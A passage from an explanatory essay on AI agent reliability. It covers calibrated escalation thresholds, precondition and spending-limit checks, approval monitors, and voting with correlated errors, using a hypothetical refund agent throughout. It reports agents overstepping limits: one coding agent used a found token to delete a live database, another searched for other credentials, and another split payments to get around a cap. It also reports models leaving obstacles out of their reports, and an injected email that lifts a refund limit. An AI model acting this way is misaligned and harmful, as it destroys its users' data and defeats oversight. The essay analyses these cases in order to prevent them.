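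The 1.20% error rate comes from only three errors in 250 released answers. Every run used the same test questions, so repeating the calibration doesn't make the figure more precise, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%, still below the 5% tolerance. The procedure probably couldn't release more answers and stay within the tolerance because the next threshold down, 0.95, let too many errors through. Even when Cho and Sun required five scores of at least 0.95 in a row, 5.7% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring several perfect scores in a row kept errors within the tolerance but released answers to at most 1.3% of questions.

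The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true error rate and the tolerance. In simulations with a 10% tolerance, the procedure needed 600 labels when the margin was five percentage points and 16,300 when it was one point. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this growth. A more accurate workflow therefore saves expert time both before and after launch. On the hard financial questions, 800 labels were not enough to approve any rule at a 5% tolerance, although the strictest rule had an error rate of only 1.5%.

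### How much review a target requires

The binomial procedure limits errors among released decisions but does not count reviewers' mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a target for the whole system, including the cases that people decide. The framework, developed at Scale AI, chooses a confidence threshold on one half of the cases and tests it on the other. A system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence range for its reliability is above the target.

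The method was applied to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent had to determine from a patient's records whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at an accuracy target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to people, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

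The review rate at a single target also depends on which confidence thresholds are available. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and met the target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and a better AUROC, but it needed review for 62% of cases, compared with 34% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than the target required.

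No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, however difficult they were. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need them to be right at least 81% of the time. The assumption also prevents any of the tested systems from exceeding 90% reliability. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people.

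A 76% target allows 24 errors in 100 cases, 240 times as many as a 99.9% target. The test estimates imply that about 16% of the verdicts Sonnet 5 released without review were wrong, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4. The study is good evidence that equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review, but neither agent was nearly reliable enough for unsupervised clinical work.

### Controlling missed requests for help

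Pilot data becomes outdated, so some methods adjust the threshold while the agent works. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) presents one that controls how often the agent acts alone in cases where help would have improved its output. This is difficult because nobody finds out whether help would have been useful unless the agent asks for it.

The method scores each case by how likely help is to be useful. The agent always asks for help when the score is above a threshold, and asks in a small random share of the other cases. The method lowers the threshold when one of these random requests is useful, so that the agent asks more often, and raises it slightly when a request above the threshold is useful. If the random share is 5%, each useful random request counts 20 times, because it represents itself and about 19 similar cases in which the agent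 didn't ask.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the miss rate stays below the target plus an allowance that shrinks over time, even if the inputs change. The allowance shrinks slowly. With 5% random requests and 95% confidence, its largest term is 84 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help was useful, and eight points after 100,000. In practice, the miss rate settled near the target much sooner. They tested three fairly old models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household robot plans and mathematics. At the same miss rate, scores learned from the text of each case led to fewer requests for help than the models' own judgement in all 12 combinations of task and model, while using the models' confidence as the score sometimes led to more.

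A limit on missed requests is different from a limit on released errors. If reviewers could correct all of the refund agent's 500 daily errors, a 10% miss rate would still release 50 errors a day, and the shop would need a miss rate below 2% to release fewer than 10. Errors the reviewer would also have made don't count as missed requests.

### What breaks the guarantees

The methods that use a pilot sample assume that future cases will resemble it. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for example from a set of trivia questions to a different set of factual questions. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests. These were severe changes, since the models got 40–84% of the new cases wrong. Thresholds that adapted to feedback also failed in 14 of the 16 tests, but when the changes were gradual, they reduced the number of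 violations from 15 in 25 to one.

A monitor that received the right answer for every case, including those it had not released, had no violations in the same 16 tests. Kotte proved that if a system gets feedback only on the cases it releases, no method can guarantee its released error rate under arbitrary changes. The shop gets answers only for the requests it escalates, unless somebody checks a sample of the released ones. If the shop checks 100 released decisions a day and the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, it will find about three errors a day instead of one, so the shop may take several days to notice the change.

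A change to the model can invalidate a threshold even if the requests stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small models with their numbers compressed to four bits and at a fixed temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. The prediction sets contained the right answer in 90.2% of cases when calibrated with the same settings, against a target of 90%. Calibrating with other settings lowered the average to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%. The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary. Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only if the generator and verifier stay fixed, and Chatrath and colleagues call for a new test after any material change to the agent or its tools. A shop that rents a model from a provider therefore needs to know when the provider updates it.

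Most of these guarantees also apply only to the average over all cases, so they can fail when the mix of cases changes. If the number of awkward requests doubled after Christmas, the error rate of a rule that releases both routine and awkward requests would rise from 2.4% to 3.5%, above the 3% tolerance, even if the agent's accuracy on each group stayed the same. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single threshold broke its error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions changed moderately. Separate thresholds for each group prevented these violations for two of three models on one benchmark, but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the method sometimes released nothing. Each group also needs enough labelled cases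 of its own, which are hard to collect for rare kinds of request.

Finally, the tests can count only the errors that the experts notice. If they overlook 30% of wrong refunds, a certified limit of 1% allows a true error rate of up to 1.4%. The labels in Cho and Sun's experiment came from the benchmark's answers and a corrected grading program, with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, rather than from financial experts assessing each answer during the pilot. Cho and Sun also dropped 377 questions, about 4% of the total, because they could not reliably determine the right answer. A shop can't drop unclear requests from its daily work, so it should include them in the pilot and decide beforehand how experts will mark them.

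## Conditions that must hold before an action is allowed

A precondition rule depends on the action rather than on the agent's confidence. The refund agent may be 99% confident that a customer is owed money, but a rule can forbid payment until the agent has an order number, the payment record shows no earlier refund, and the amount is within the agent's authority. The rule applies to every payment, so it stops even confident mistakes if a condition is unmet. It can't stop a payment that meets every condition and is still wrong, such as a refund for a vase that the customer broke.

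### Missing information, unverified facts and missing authority

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian sort unmet preconditions into three kinds of gap, each with its own recovery step.

A specification gap occurs when the agent lacks information that the action requires. Each software tool's definition lists its required fields, so a program can find the gap without interpreting the request. The agent should ask for the missing item by name and say what it will do once it has the information.

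A verification gap occurs when the agent can't confirm a fact the action depends on, or can't tell whether its previous action worked. For example, a web page may be out of date, or a payment service may return an unclear reply. The agent should run one limited check, continue if that settles the question, and otherwise hand the case to a person.

An authority gap exists when the user hasn't approved an action that would create a commitment or have a large effect. The agent should prepare the action, state exactly what it will change and ask for approval. The company has to decide beforehand which actions need approval, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite two failures from a Microsoft list. An agent told to "get rid of" one record deleted the whole database table, and a personnel agent dismissed an employee when a manager had only asked for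 advice.

### A bonus for Sarah

In one of their examples, a user tells a personnel agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus. The company employs Sarah Jones, a junior analyst, and Sarah Smith, a senior engineer. The payment tool requires an employee number, an amount and a reason.

1. **Required fields.** Before the tool runs, a program finds the amount but no reason and no single employee number. It blocks the payment and returns the names of the two missing fields, and the agent asks the user for them.
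2. **Approval.** Suppose the user names Sarah Smith and gives a reason. A separate language model, the guard, now reads the conversation and looks for explicit approval of the payment. It finds none and blocks the payment again, so the agent asks the user to confirm $500 for Sarah Smith.
3. **Result.** After the payment, a program reads the company's ledger up to five times, half a second apart. If the number of entries rises from two to three, the agent can report success. If it doesn't rise, the agent must report that it could not verify the payment.

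The ledger check runs too late to prevent a wrong bonus, but it can stop the agent from reporting a payment that never happened or taking further steps that depend on it. The check is crude, since a new entry doesn't prove that the right person got the right amount, and a payment system that takes a minute to update would trigger a false warning.

### The test on 144 scenarios

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the checks in simulated personnel and server-administration work. They adapted 24 scenarios from published benchmarks and had a language model write five variations of each, making 144 in all. Of these, 120 were hazardous, and the agent was supposed to stop or pause. The other 24 were safe, and the user had explicitly approved the action.

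They ran seven models under three conditions. The baseline prompt told the agent to work efficiently and not delay. The prompt-only condition asked it to avoid guessing and to try to make sure the user wanted any sensitive operation. The checkpoint condition added the software checks and an instruction not to ask again once the user had approved.

Each cell of the table gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, followed by the share of safe scenarios in which it did the work without asking further questions.

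| Model | Baseline | Prompt only | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

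With the software checks, every model stopped in 87.5–91% of hazardous scenarios and completed 75–92% of safe ones. The prompt alone had unpredictable effects. It made GPT-4o ask for confirmation almost every time, even after the user had already confirmed, but made the Gemini models both safer and more useful.

The gain in usability may come from the prompt rather than the software. Only the checkpoint prompt included an instruction not to ask twice, and that instruction alone could explain much of GPT-4o's recovery from 4% to 92%. The usability figures are also based on 24 scenarios, probably variations of four originals, so each scenario accounts for about four percentage points.

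The remaining failures are hard to interpret. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute them to agents that declined in text without calling a tool, so the checks never ran. If that is right, nothing hazardous happened in those cases, and the faults were in the scoring and the missing log entry. But they don't report how many of the 11 to 15 failures per model ended in an action, and the guard is itself a language model that can mistakenly find that approval was given.

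The difference matters a lot for a strict target. If the checks really let through 10% of hazardous actions, and 1% of the refund agent's 10,000 daily requests were hazardous, the resulting 10 errors a day would use up the shop's whole allowance of one error per 1,000 requests, before counting any other mistakes. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence, because checks that miss 2.5% of hazardous actions have about a 5% chance of passing 120 independent scenarios without a failure, and variations on 20 originals are far from independent.

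### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

A model weighs a rule in its prompt against everything else it reads, including text from an attacker. If a customer's email claims that a manager has lifted the refund limit, the model may act on that claim. A program between the model and the payment tool runs on every call and is unaffected by the email. In one test scenario, the user asks the agent to restart a server and adds a command that would erase the server's files. A tool that accepts only names from a fixed list of servers can reject this without judging the user's intentions.

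Software can reliably check conditions that depend on facts it can look up, such as an amount or an order number. Approval depends on what the user means, so a program that searches for "yes" or "confirm" would miss "go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed". Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore use the guard model to check approval. It receives the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent's arguments can't affect its decision. This makes the check harder to fool, but someone again has to measure its error rate.

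Somebody also has to specify the required fields, approvals and checks for every tool. A small team can do this for a refund desk with five tools, but a company with hundreds of tools needs experts in each area and someone with the authority to settle the rules.

### Limits on single and repeated actions

Many useful limits can be enforced without a language model. For example, a payment service can enforce a limit by comparing two numbers, which is far easier than the checks a monitor in a driverless car must make.

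| Limit | Example for the refund agent | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent's account can pay refunds but can't change bank details or delete orders | Wrong refunds |
| Spending limit | Refunds over $500 need a person's approval | Any number of smaller wrong refunds |
| Dry run | Before refunding everyone who bought a recalled product, the system lists the orders and the total without paying | A wrong list that looks plausible |
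| Reversible operation | Payments wait an hour, and staff can cancel them | Mistakes that nobody notices within the hour |
| Cumulative limit | Automatic payments stop when the day's total is unusually high | Losses too small to reach the limit |

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. Suppose a fraudster finds a type of false claim that the agent accepts, and files 100 of them for $480 each. Each claim is under the $500 limit, so the agent pays them all and the shop loses $48,000.

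The shop could add a limit of $1,000 per bank account in any 30 days. Two refunds of $480 would pass, and the third would go to a person. A fraudster with 100 accounts could get around this limit, so the shop also needs a limit on total daily refunds. If it normally pays out $300,000 a day and stops automatic payments at $330,000, at most 62 of the false refunds get through on a normal day, and the rest go to people. However, a genuine rush of returns after Christmas will hit the same limit.

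Cumulative limits also prevent an agent from splitting a payment to get around a per-payment limit. If a rule blocks a $900 refund, an agent may try to finish its task by issuing two $450 refunds. The payment service should keep the running total itself, because several copies of the agent running at once might each read the total before the others' payments appear in it.

### The PocketOS deletion

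On 24 April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) bases its account on an interview with PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, and on Crane's own post.

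To do this, the agent looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave full access to Railway, including permission to delete volumes. The volume had the same name in the staging and live environments, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. The agent deleted the live database and its backups in a single call that took nine seconds, and the rental companies lost their reservation records.

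PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, according to Crane's post (as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent composed this list after the event, so it is poor evidence of why the agent broke the rules, but it does show that the written rules did not stop the agent.

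The deletion did not meet the authority precondition, because nobody had approved it or given the agent that token for its task. The agent also acted without confirming which environment the volume belonged to. Checking would have saved the live data, but even deleting the staging volume would have been unauthorised.

The most direct safeguard would have been a token with narrower permissions. The token the agent used was meant for adding and removing web domains. If it had worked only for that, Railway would have refused the deletion whatever the agent decided. A check built into the agent's official tools might have missed the call, because the agent used a credential it had found for itself, so the limit has to be in the system that holds the data.

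A delay would also have limited the damage. Railway already had a delayed-delete feature, but deletions through its API took effect immediately and could not be undone, as the company acknowledged in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes. Railway recovered the data within days and extended its 48-hour delay to cover API deletions.

### Approval prompts and automatic checks

One possible condition is that a person must approve every risky step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require this by default, and its users approved almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests that they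 read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the approval prompts switched off.

Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in an artificial environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers working on real projects may be more careful, because the testers had no code of their own to lose, but the gap is still large. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected only six that the check allowed.

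The automatic check, called auto mode, became the default for individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. For most other actions, a second model compares the agent's planned action with the user's request. This model isn't given the agent's explanations, for the same reason that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's guard isn't given the agent's reasoning. When it blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides instead.

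The actions it blocks closely match the three gaps. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did.

Authority is the hardest of the three conditions to automate. In an early test, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the developers examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

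Anthropic later strengthened the check with help from the safety firm Apollo Research, and the check's miss rate on a set of deliberately malicious actions fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

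These results are a good reason to replace routine prompts, but they fall far short of 99.9% reliability. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also designed the check never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. This works only when the check recognises the action, so it is safer not to give the agent permission in the first place.

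### Unreported obstacles

When a precondition fails, whoever takes over needs to know what stopped the work, but agents don't always tell them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the system card's summary that the models did about as well as their predecessor on most other alignment tests. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

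If the refund agent can't open the payment record and doesn't mention it, its report may look the same as one from an agent that opened the record and found no earlier refund. The payment software should therefore require proof that the lookup succeeded rather than rely on the agent's summary.

The software can also record each stop. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the record to include the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, the recovery step and the outcome. In their test, the software checks always named the unmet condition when they blocked an action. In the baseline, without these checks, Llama 3.1 8B named it in only 49% of the cases where it stopped.

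### Needless refusals

Rules like these also stop actions that were fine. At 75–92% usability, between 8% and 25% of properly approved requests don't go through smoothly. If that rate applied to all of the refund agent's requests, there would be roughly 800 to 2,500 needless stops a day. The checks can also irritate users. In the bonus example, the user had to approve a payment they had already asked for.

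Much of this friction is avoidable. The agent could use one message to ask which Sarah, for what reason and whether to pay. Only consequential actions need checks. In the 144 scenarios, the agents' tools for booking travel and ordering lunch required no checks. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, the check would wrongly block 40 of every 10,000 actions, but after each block the agent would usually just try once more, without involving a person.

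Whether a rule is worth the friction it adds depends on cost, as the escalation threshold does. At the shop's usual prices, and if reviewers never err, a rule that sends payments to a person pays for itself when at least one in 15 of the payments it stops would have been a mistake. The shop should narrow or drop any rule that falls short of this.

Better models reduce the need for such rules but don't remove it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in difficult business scenarios, such as ones where an agent might delete data. On WorkBench, a test of 690 workplace tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent caused unintended harm fell from 26% for GPT-4 in 2024 to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, according to gentic.news. That is still 25 times the shop's limit of one in 1,000. Well-drawn rules also get in the way less as models improve,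 because the agents less often try to do something they shouldn't.

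## Lowering the error rate with redundancy, checks and smaller steps

Even after escalation, the refund agent makes 80 errors a day on routine requests, and engineers can't identify them from its confidence score. A better model would make fewer, but engineers can also reduce errors with the models they already have.

### Voting and common causes

Suppose three components answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the system adopts the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

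3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. With nine components it falls to 0.003%.

Now suppose that every component gets the same 2% of questions wrong, and that errors on the other questions remain independent. If each component is still wrong 5% of the time overall, it is wrong on about 3.1% of those other questions. The majority of three is then wrong about 2.3% of the time. Adding six more components lowers this by only about 0.3 percentage points, to roughly the 2% that every component gets wrong.

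The shared 2% is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general version of this model. With probability q, a shared problem raises every voter's error rate from p to r. If H(x) is the chance that most of the voters are wrong when each errs independently at rate x, the majority's error rate is

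(1 − q)H(p) + qH(r).

The example above sets r to 1. If a shared problem makes each voter wrong more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong in those cases.

If the refund agent used a majority vote of three models that each get 99% of routine requests right, it would make about two errors a day if the models' errors were independent. It would make about 25 if all three failed on the same 0.3% of requests. To stay below 10 a day, the shop can tolerate about one shared error in 1,000 requests, or roughly a tenth of each model's errors.

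### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The need to estimate what share of errors several programs have in common first arose in software engineering, with programs written by people. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the system votes on the outputs. Early calculations of its reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a reference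 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared faults were mathematical mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees at the chosen point. Programmers who had never met made the same mistakes, and the joint failures involved programs from both universities.

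Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to develop N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's development process was too casual, its testing inadequate and its program too small. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. They found no evidence that the critics' later study, which supposedly contradicted theirs, had tested independence. A NASA study of 20 programs did test the independence assumption and also rejected it.

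The objection about size is harder to dismiss, since the versions were only a few hundred lines long and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this program, and they did not conclude that voting is useless. Their reply reports that majority voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 700 per million inputs to 40. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that voting would have cut it to about one. Voting therefore helped a lot, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

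In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Changing the language or the coding agent did not prevent these shared failures, and many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

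Most of these failures came from one misunderstanding. The task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary when the points form a long, thin triangle.

Voting within each possible trio of programs lowered the average from 387 failures per million to 131. This exaggerates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and voting is good at removing an outlier like that. Voting can't remove the circle mistake when two programs in a trio make it, and almost a third of the trios still failed on some inputs.

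### Shared errors in language models

Language models resemble one another partly because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies, which limits the benefit of combining the best models.

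Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If k voters have an average error correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. An unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6 (1/0.39). The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for independent voters with the same individual error patterns. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree on these questions, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so the models may do better on clear-cut refund decisions.

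Pairwise correlations also don't show how often all the models fail on the same question. If three models are each wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measures the joint failure rate directly. If all the models are wrong together on a share β of the questions, a vote that selects one of their answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. For 67 models from 21 providers, β was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems, over twice what the pairwise correlations predicted. That figure rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

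Using models from different companies is the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

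With probes that read the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the rate of shared mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the second model's accuracy matters more than its family.

That advice suits models that are often wrong, but correlation becomes more important as models improve. If two models each err on 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both err on 0.01% of cases. At a correlation of 0.26, both err on 0.27%. If the shop released a routine refund decision only when two such models agreed, they would disagree on about 117 requests a day, which would go to people, and make the same mistake on about 21. That is far fewer than the 80 errors from one model alone, for a modest amount of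 review, but it is still twice the limit.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works better when each vote is about a very small decision. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks to another peg takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The reasoning models of the time failed beyond five or six disks when they had to produce the whole solution at once.

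The method has three parts:

1. **Minimal steps.** Each call to the model produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the positions of the disks. The model returns its move and the new positions, which go into the next prompt.
2. **Voting by a margin.** The program asks for the same step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
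3. **Discarding suspicious answers.** The program throws away any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and asks again. It doesn't try to repair the format, because a model that gets the format wrong has often got confused earlier.

If a single answer is right with probability p, where p is above one half, and the votes are independent, the right answer wins a step with probability

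1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

This assumes all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case. The chance of finishing s steps without an error is the same expression raised to the power s. The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of no errors at 99% accuracy per answer | Chance of no errors at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
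| 2 | Practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

One extra vote of margin can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If one answer costs c and a share v of the answers pass the format check, the total cost is about

c × s × k / (v(2p − 1)).

At 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three, that is slightly more than three valid answers per step, or about 3.1 million in all.

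Larger steps would make the same method far more expensive, because a vote counts only if every move in the group is right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formulas, at 99% accuracy and a 95% chance of overall success, putting 100 moves in each call about doubles the cost, and putting in 1,000 multiplies it by more than 10,000.

The researchers first estimated error rates and prices for several models on a sample of steps. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, with a lead of three. More expensive reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more even if they had never made a mistake, because the researchers would still have had to pay for a million steps.

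The run finished with no errors. Most steps needed only the first three votes, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially with further voting. One step took 18 votes. In both wrong answers printed in the paper, the model misread the same peg, mistaking the bottom disk, number 14, for the top one, number 2. It then illegally moved disk 13 onto that peg. Repeated calls to one model can therefore produce correlated errors, even on a tiny task.

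Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly with errors of this kind. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. When the researchers allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting, both votes were wrong much more often than that.

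### Why the puzzle is a favourable case

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The model only had to follow a procedure the researchers supplied, which always works. A short list of numbers describes the puzzle's whole position, every step has exactly one right answer, and a program can compare two answers character by character. The steps are also about equally hard, so a sample of them gives a good estimate of p for the rest.

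*LEAD* (2026) examines Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a model has to keep track of long rows of identical pieces. Most errors came from updating the board incorrectly. Updating is easier in the Towers of Hanoi because every disk has its own number.

In office work, steps also depend on each other. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides a decision about value-added tax into five parts: classifying the transaction, finding the jurisdiction, choosing the rate, checking for exemptions and deciding whether the buyer must account for the tax. A wrong classification can bias all the later parts, and voting on those parts won't help if every voter starts from it.

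Some refund steps resemble a move in the puzzle. Finding an order number in an email has one right answer, so several models can vote on it. Deciding whether a customer or a courier broke a vase has no procedure that always works, and asking the question 18 times doesn't produce new evidence. Meyerson and colleagues leave extending the method to open-ended planning for future work. In an encouraging preliminary test, agents that divided up the work themselves multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% success, but multiplication also has one right answer.

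### Checks stronger than another opinion

Both wrong answers in the 18-vote step broke the rules of the puzzle, so a few lines of ordinary code could have rejected them. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the entire puzzle. They didn't use one because they wanted to study language models, but a company has no reason to avoid it.

For the refund agent, a model may be the best way to read a customer's email. Once it has found the order number, code can look up the price, subtract earlier refunds and calculate the amount. If the agent's 80 daily errors on routine requests were spread evenly over its five steps, and code did three of those steps perfectly (finding the order, calculating the amount and paying), the errors would fall to 32 a day. These would come from reading the request and applying the policy, so the shop could concentrate its voting and testing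 on those two steps.

Code can be wrong too, especially if a model wrote it. Testing is slow to find rare failures. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million, about as many as the circle mistake did, has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. Programmers can also repeat their own misunderstandings in the tests they write. If a coding agent writes a program that wrongly requires the circle to pass through all three points, it will probably write tests that expect the same wrong answer.

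Before a program runs, a type system checks that each operation receives the right kind of data. It can stop a programmer from passing an order number to a payment function that takes an amount, or from adding dollars to euros. It can't detect a wrong value of the right kind. One of the Knight and Leveson programs failed 1,297 times because it used the vertical coordinate of the wrong point. The compiler had accepted the program because both coordinates were ordinary numbers.

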